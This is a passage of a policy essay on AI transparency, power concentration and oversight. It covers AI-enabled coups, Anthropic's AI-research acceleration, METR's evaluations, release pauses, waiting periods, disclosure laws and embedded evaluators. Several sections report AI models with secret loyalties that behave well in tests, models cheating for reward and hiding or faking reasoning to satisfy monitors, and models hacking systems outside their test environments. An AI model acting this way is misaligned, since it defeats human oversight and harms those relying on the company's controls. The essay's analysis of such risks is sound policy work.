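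This shows that publicity isn't enough, though it may still help. Kokotajlo wrote that with publicity the same tiny and biased group would still decide, but would hear from a much wider range of people first. Timing also matters, because before the AI exists, its makers still depend on staff, electricity suppliers, investors and courts, who can all obstruct a plan they know about.

The commenter also concedes that a mixed group of idealists and psychopaths might give the AI decent goals, because each psychopath would have to pretend to be decent in front of the idealists. If so, having to pretend in front of legislators and 10,000 researchers might have a greater effect, which helps Kokotajlo's case. But those people would need to know what goals the company was really giving the system, so publishing test scores alone wouldn't be enough.

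### How a few people could seize power

People who seize a country normally need many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

The most direct way to remove human checks on power is to replace the people with AI. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed only the head of state, nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order. The same could happen inside an AI company. Employees can object to a dangerous plan, resign or warn the public, but a chief executive whose research staff consisted mostly of AI would have few employees who could do so. Kokotajlo predicts that AGI will let research go on with fewer humans, which would also mean fewer potential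 whistleblowers.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A developer, or one employee with enough access, might train a model to behave normally in every test while secretly serving a particular person or group. If that model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A government might eventually put these later models in charge of weapons without knowing whom they would obey. This way of gaining power depends heavily on secrecy, and is easiest when few people can examine the model and most of its examiners are AI systems with the same loyalty.

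A small group with exclusive access to a very capable AI could use it to seize power even if the AI had no hidden goals. The group could run many copies of it, and this advantage grows as the company's internal models get further ahead of those available outside. Companies can build a model to refuse requests for help with a coup, but this does little if their leaders can switch off the restriction for themselves.

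Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against helping with coups that apply to a company's own leaders, outside audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups. Restricted access like that which Anthropic arranged for Mythos partly meets the third recommendation, though Anthropic chose the groups.

### What Anthropic has published about AI building AI

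In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The following month Anthropic published internal figures in *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't always better. In the March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

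Its tests of research ability are more informative because they compare models on the same task. In one, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude for a next step without showing it what happened later. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But for 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

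Anthropic later let a small outside team from METR study internal data and interview about 15 employees over 11 weeks between August and October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

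METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. This arrangement is sensible if the information would help rivals, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

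METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike the company, finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines roughly as progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its review and had not seen the redacted evidence.

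### Staff who think the models are too dangerous to release

The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

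The sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

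One idea under discussion was to keep future frontier models internal and let outsiders benefit through products built with them. This would resemble the situation Kokotajlo had warned about, except that the public would know the models existed. Mills's sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how senior they were or how typical their views are. But some of the power of unreleased models was already visible. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

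OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Six days later Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

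A pause in releases protects the public from misuse, but it widens the gap between the models the company can use and those the public can use if the company keeps using the unreleased models itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and it used the delay in its next training run to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

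### A waiting period before a model helps to build its successor

In the same November essay, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He doesn't want to ban routine uses such as writing code that filters data, which AI companies have used models for for years. Under his proposal, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones, and a qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

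As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Safety research can start immediately. Anthropic decides which models qualify and whether research counts as safety or capabilities work, a distinction that safety researchers have often found hard to judge. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

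Making researchers wait to use a new model slows research more when models are improving quickly, because they work with an older model in the meantime. If AI progress doubles the speed of research every D days, then with a wait of W days, researchers always use a model that is W days old and work at 2^(−W/D) of the speed they could reach with the newest one.

| Wait | Speed if it doubles every 120 days | Speed if it doubles every 30 days |
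|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% | 72% |
| 60 days | 71% | 25% |
| 90 days | 59% | 13% |

The doubling times are invented, but the table shows an advantage of the proposal. A fixed wait does little while progress is slow and much more if progress starts to accelerate out of control. Amodei calls it "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

More detailed modelling suggests that the delays would be modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026),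 in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. Both estimates use the same group's model of AI progress, so they don't really confirm each other.

Amodei had hoped that slowing down could add a year or two, but on these estimates his waiting period would add a few months. Lifland still welcomes the wait, partly as practice, and wants it to be longer. He thinks Anthropic's six-week training delay matters less. In his model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

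### Patel's amendment

Patel likes the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during it. Under his amendment, a company could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been public for at least 90 days. The company could take as long as it liked to add safeguards before release. The public version could refuse dangerous requests and even advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to catch up while American companies waited. In his example, Anthropic could have used Mythos in its own AI research only after Fable, the version with strict safeguards, had been public for 90 days.

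The two rules would have had very different effects in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so 90 days would have ended on 7 September, or on 26 September if the 19 days when the government's order kept the model offline didn't count. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview by March. Patel's rule would have delayed that use by about six months, compared with two weeks under a 14-day wait.

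The amendment would also change a company's incentives. Work on a public release now takes time away from the next model. Under the amendment, the company couldn't start using a model for that research until it had done the release work, so keeping the model private would no longer help it get ahead. Patel hopes this would also alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and prevent an extreme concentration of power in the leading company. But a company in a hurry would have a new reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic's current pause would also set the company back much more, because it couldn't use the paused models to develop new ones.

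Amodei's version limits how fast a company can move, but it doesn't require the company to tell anyone how far it has got, so the company can keep this from the public for as long as it likes. Any such requirement would have to come from his other proposals, such as embedded evaluators.

### Is a model too dangerous to release also too dangerous to use?

Patel mainly argues that a company shouldn't be able to call a model too dangerous for the public and then let it build the next generation of AI. He compares this to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He thinks that before a company trusts a model to build its successor, it must solve at least the problems it would have to solve for a public release. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, it can't trust them to catch a group of AI agents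 tampering with the training data of future models.

The argument is strong when the danger comes from the model itself. Mills's sources worried about models that cheat and disguise their reasoning. Such a model would probably be more dangerous inside the company, where it might have access to training data and security systems, than in a customer's web browser. If the sources are right, keeping such models for internal use would be the wrong response.

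It is much weaker when the danger comes from users. Imagine a model that does exactly what it is told. It has no wish to sabotage anything, but it can explain how to make a biological weapon, and a determined user has a 2% chance of getting past its safeguards. Suppose that 100 million people use it and that one in a million of them tries. The chance that at least one of those 100 people succeeds is

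1 − 0.98^100,

or about 87%. If only 5,000 employees can use the model and they are no more malicious than the public, the chance is about 0.01%. The model and its safeguards are the same in both cases. A company could reasonably refuse to release it and still use it for research, and this was roughly Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos in April.

Patel partly answers this, since he would let the company release a version with stronger safeguards. But if such safeguards don't exist, his rule would bar the company from using an obedient model in research because strangers might misuse it. The rule might still be worth having as a check on the company's power, but that is a separate argument from the one about the pit bull.

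Misuse filters and internal monitors also do different jobs. A filter may fail because a harmless question about viruses looks just like a harmful one, but that is little evidence about whether a monitor would notice an agent changing its successor's training data. A company can also record everything a model does inside the company and cut it off from the internet, but it can't easily do either with the models its customers use.

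A model trying to escape control would behave much like a determined attacker, and a monitor that people can outwit may not stop an AI that is cleverer than they are. Recording everything helps only if someone checks the records. Anthropic says human review of code has become a bottleneck, and it now uses Claude to review proposed changes. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past failures of its website and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Those bugs were accidents, and deliberate sabotage would presumably be harder to spot.

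It is also doubtful that a model which causes no trouble in public is safe to use for building its successor. AdamYedidia found most of Patel's essay very convincing but was less persuaded by this claim. If the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, 90 days of public use reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves when it does that research. A model with a secret loyalty might also behave well until it had something worth sabotaging.

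For a model whose main danger is misuse, Kokotajlo's older proposal looks better than a full public release. Thousands of monitored researchers could study the version the company uses internally, including how it does AI research, without the company making it available to everyone, including criminals. Somebody outside the company would need to choose the researchers, because the company could pick people who were unlikely to embarrass it.

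## Laws and agreements that require disclosure

Developers still decide most of what the public learns about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models. According to Stanford HAI, the 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

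The average had been 58 in 2024. Some of the fall occurred because the researchers revised their criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But the new companies don't account for all of it, since even if all four had scored 14, the other nine would have averaged only about 52. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Google published its technical report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

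The whole industry is opaque about the data companies train on, the computation they use for training, how people use the models, and how the models affect society. IBM, though, is the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

The index measures how much a company discloses, not the importance of what it leaves out. A company could score well by publishing a lot about its released models without mentioning a stronger one it uses internally. Scores differ greatly between companies, and the researchers conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because the companies have no common incentive to disclose. A law could give all of them that incentive.

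### Rules in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now deal with disclosure by frontier developers. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Those above the same two thresholds | Companies that sign; the safety chapter applies to models that pose a "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
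| What they must publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where these help to reduce systemic risk |
| What goes only to a regulator | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Similar summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
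| What they may leave out in public | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Commercially sensitive details, and anything that would weaken the safeguards |
| Internal deployment | Covered | Covered | Partly covered: assessment starts before release, but only for models bound for the EU market |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
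| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

The American laws require more disclosure to the public than the European system, which requires more disclosure to officials. A European who wants to know about a new model's risks may learn more from a report that California requires than from anything the Code requires. The Code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety, though the AI Act still binds both companies.

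SB 53 covers internal use, which matters a lot if companies start keeping their best models to themselves. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But the state doesn't prescribe the tests, so the office may not be able to tell from a reassuring summary how thorough the assessment was.

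SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, but they write it themselves. They can weaken it at any time, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prohibit the change.

One clause in SB 53 is relevant to people who play down the danger to keep their influence. It prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The clause doesn't prohibit silence or vague answers that aren't misleading.

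For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer that expected to lose several billion dollars by disclosing a bad test result would hardly notice a $1 million fine, although it might worry more about the scandal if the violation became public.

### Why make disclosure compulsory?

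Governor Newsom commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy after he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 follows many of its recommendations. The report argues for transparency because companies know far more about their technology than governments do, and governments can't write good rules about dangers they don't know about. The report's historical examples include tobacco companies, which publicly denied that smoking caused cancer when their own research showed that it did, and oil companies, whose scientists had predicted global warming quite accurately. Earlier disclosure might have let governments act sooner.

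Unlike tobacco executives, the heads of AI companies, including Amodei, often talk about the danger of their products, so outsiders can learn of their worries without a disclosure law. Companies have been much less forthcoming about what outsiders need to know: which tests a model failed, what it did when it got out of its test environment, and whether the safeguards work.

The usual objection is that such details are trade secrets. Some are, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing power and training information among the details the company considers commercially sensitive. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index's list and stay in business. But IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model, so its score doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI could publish their training data without much harm to their business.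 It does make the objection look weak for topics such as energy use, where disclosure reveals little about how to build a model.

SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents it requires them to publish. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than allowing unmarked cuts, because an investigator can later compare the two versions. But the company still decides what to remove, and cautious lawyers will tend to remove too much.

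### Security by obscurity

Some developers also argue that publishing details of their safeguards would help attackers. People in computer security have long heard this argument and mostly distrust it. They call it "security by obscurity", meaning that a system is safe only while nobody knows how it works.

Distrust of security that depends on secrecy is older than computers. During the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked two British locks that their makers had advertised as unpickable. People complained that discussing locks' weaknesses would help burglars, and his defenders replied that burglars already knew about them. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the rule that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key.

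The chipmaker NXP ignored that rule when it kept secret the cipher in its Mifare Classic cards, which passengers used to pay for public transport in London and the Netherlands. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University worked out the cipher and found they could copy the cards. NXP asked a court to stop them from publishing, but the judge refused. Millions of people had relied for years on a weak cipher that outside experts could have rejected at the start.

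These stories are good evidence that designers overlook flaws in their own work, but weaker evidence that secrecy usually fails, because people seldom hear about the secret designs that nobody broke.

The comparison with AI is also flawed in several ways. Kerckhoffs's rule works because a cipher has a small secret part, the key, which its users can replace if it leaks. A model has no equivalent. Its weights contain everything it can do, and a company can't recall them once they are out. Nobody can undo the public's knowledge of how to make a pathogen, whereas a cardmaker can replace a weak cipher with a better one. Developers also often can't completely fix a weakness in a model. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, but no one can promise that a similar technique won't work.

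The history supports inspection by skilled outsiders who want to find flaws, though they don't always have to publish everything they find. A company can let them attack its safeguards in private, fix what it can, and then publish how often they succeeded. It can tell people that a working attack exists without revealing the attack itself.

### Rivals, and readers who do nothing

Disclosure can also help rivals. Lawmakers can avoid much of this by having developers report sensitive information only to a regulator, but competitors can nearly always learn something from a useful public warning.

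A more discouraging possibility is that disclosure changes nothing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's leaked prospectus, in which the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors went on to buy $81 billion of shares, so the warning evidently didn't put them off. It may even have persuaded some of them that the technology was powerful.

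Insiders can also ignore warnings. Basu adds that, on the day of the White House meeting, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In that case, the executives had the facts and the authority to act on them.

Specific disclosures seem to be more useful than general ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that models had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects these reports with a clause in the agreement that the companies signed in September, under which they should make sure that their models don't hack into systems. That promise doesn't itself fix the problem, but the disclosures at least gave politicians and journalists something much more definite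 to ask about than a general warning that the technology may be dangerous.

Disclosure is also more likely to have an effect when someone has the power to act on it. A regulator who can fine a company or delay a release can respond to a bad test result that way, while a member of the public can usually do little more than stop being a customer.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all signed. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

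1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and after deployment, and stops them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

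The board committee is a sensible idea because it would give directors like those who fired Altman a source of information other than the chief executive. But all four layers report to the company's own board rather than to the government or the public.

The layers give more protection if they can make different mistakes. If the internal team, the auditor and the board committee would each miss a given problem 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If the auditor and the committee see only what the internal team shows them, they miss everything it misses, and the figure rises to 20%. The short text that the companies signed lets them decide what the auditor sees.

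The accord creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies already followed several of the practices and such controls don't always work. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

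### What happened in Congress

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that one objection can stop. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), which cites Warner's office. The companies therefore left Washington with a voluntary agreement and no new law, though the objection doesn't show how a vote would have gone.

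Cruz was negotiating a different bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that those talks had also halted and that Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement.

Any federal bill must also settle whether it replaces state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, allowed the government to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. A bill like that could give the government much more power over a dangerous model while removing the rules that require companies to tell the public about it. Whether this is a worthwhile tradeoff depends on what the federal bill requires companies to publish.

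OpenAI's June blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Companies would then have one set of rules to follow. But the states have been doing nearly all of the experimenting, and Congress might not keep the federal version up to date.

### Amodei's legislative principles

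In November Amodei proposed five elements that any federal law on frontier AI should contain:

1. **Risk assessment requirements**, building on what California already asks of companies that release models.
2. **Testing and auditing** of the models and the company's practices.
3. **Embedded evaluators**, who work inside the company.
4. **Speed limits** to prevent full recursive self-improvement, including a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next.
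5. **Pacing the frontier**, so that governments and companies can slow development down when safety requires it.

The first three are mostly about finding things out, and the other two depend on them. An official can't enforce a waiting period without knowing when the company finished the model and what its staff have used it for since.

Amodei's position on state laws seems to have changed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted a federal law to override state rules only on the safety functions it covered. States could still have dealt with matters such as child safety, but they couldn't have gone further on catastrophic risk. In November he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz's view is almost the opposite of Amodei's earlier one. He could accept federal rules that override state rules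 on deepfakes or child safety, but not on frontier models.

The older framework would also have gone beyond the state laws by requiring companies to report regularly on their overall risks and to work regularly with independent evaluators. Anthropic already does both, but such a law could force a less transparent competitor to publish a great deal.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers used to get a model after training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model, and nobody can test these by sending questions to a finished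 model. Apollo says tests at the end could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it isn't neutral, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by mid-October Anthropic had begun to keep its promise to let such evaluators in. Six people from METR got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues. These conversations could matter more than the equipment, because employees often know about a problem before anyone has written it down.

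METR reports to the public, not to a government. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

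These terms are narrower than those for METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that study. The October terms might produce a more useful report, but they might not if Anthropic decides that most of the interesting evidence is about model architectures.

It is less clear who can remove the evaluators. Before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. If Anthropic expelled METR, the only obvious penalty would be bad publicity. That would deter a company that markets itself as careful to some extent, but the deterrent may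 be weakest when the evaluators have found something the company badly wants to hide.

Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these would have to decline an audit. But the field is so small that a rule this strict might exclude most of the people who could understand what they were evaluating. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that their results are hard to compare when each uses a different method.

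Financial independence is another difficulty. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but the joint project gives it a reason to stay on good terms with its partner, and the public will reasonably wonder whether its reports are impartial.

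Anthropic admits that nobody has settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could help. A government could reduce a company's control over its own evaluation by paying evaluators from a levy on all developers, choosing which evaluator goes to which company, and requiring a public explanation whenever an evaluator leaves early.

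A company can also weaken an evaluator without removing it. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR. Whatever the reason, his former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell METR, even if the official rules encourage them to talk.

### Sorting one finding by who may see it

A company could share different information with different readers. For example, many people have a claim to know METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while rivals would like to know how Anthropic achieved the speedup.

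| Information | Who could receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate, how uncertain it is, and whether the company has crossed its own warning threshold | The public | Everyone is affected by the pace of AI, and a rival can't build anything from these facts |
| What kinds of evidence the company removed, and whether the conclusions depend on it | The public | Readers can judge how far to trust the rest |
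| Test results of unreleased models, dates of internal use, and computing power spent on AI research | A regulator, in confidence | Officials need them to check the estimate, but rivals could use them to work out how close the race is |
| The training methods and code behind the improvement | Nobody outside, though evaluators can inspect them on the company's machines | A rival could copy them |
| The model's weights | Nobody outside | A thief could run the model without any safeguards |

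METR has already published roughly what the table assigns to the public. For its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR read a private version, while the public got a redacted one. No regulator routinely reads the private version. California's office receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but a company's own summary isn't enough to check its estimate.

People will disagree most about the middle row. Amodei's waiting period would require officials to know the dates of internal use, and Ritchie has argued that the public should have the figures on computing power as well. Anthropic would probably reply that such figures could help competitors. A regulator who had seen both versions could decide between them, and could release information once it was no longer useful to a rival. For example, disclosing when a company's staff started using a model seems unlikely to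 do harm six months after the model's release.
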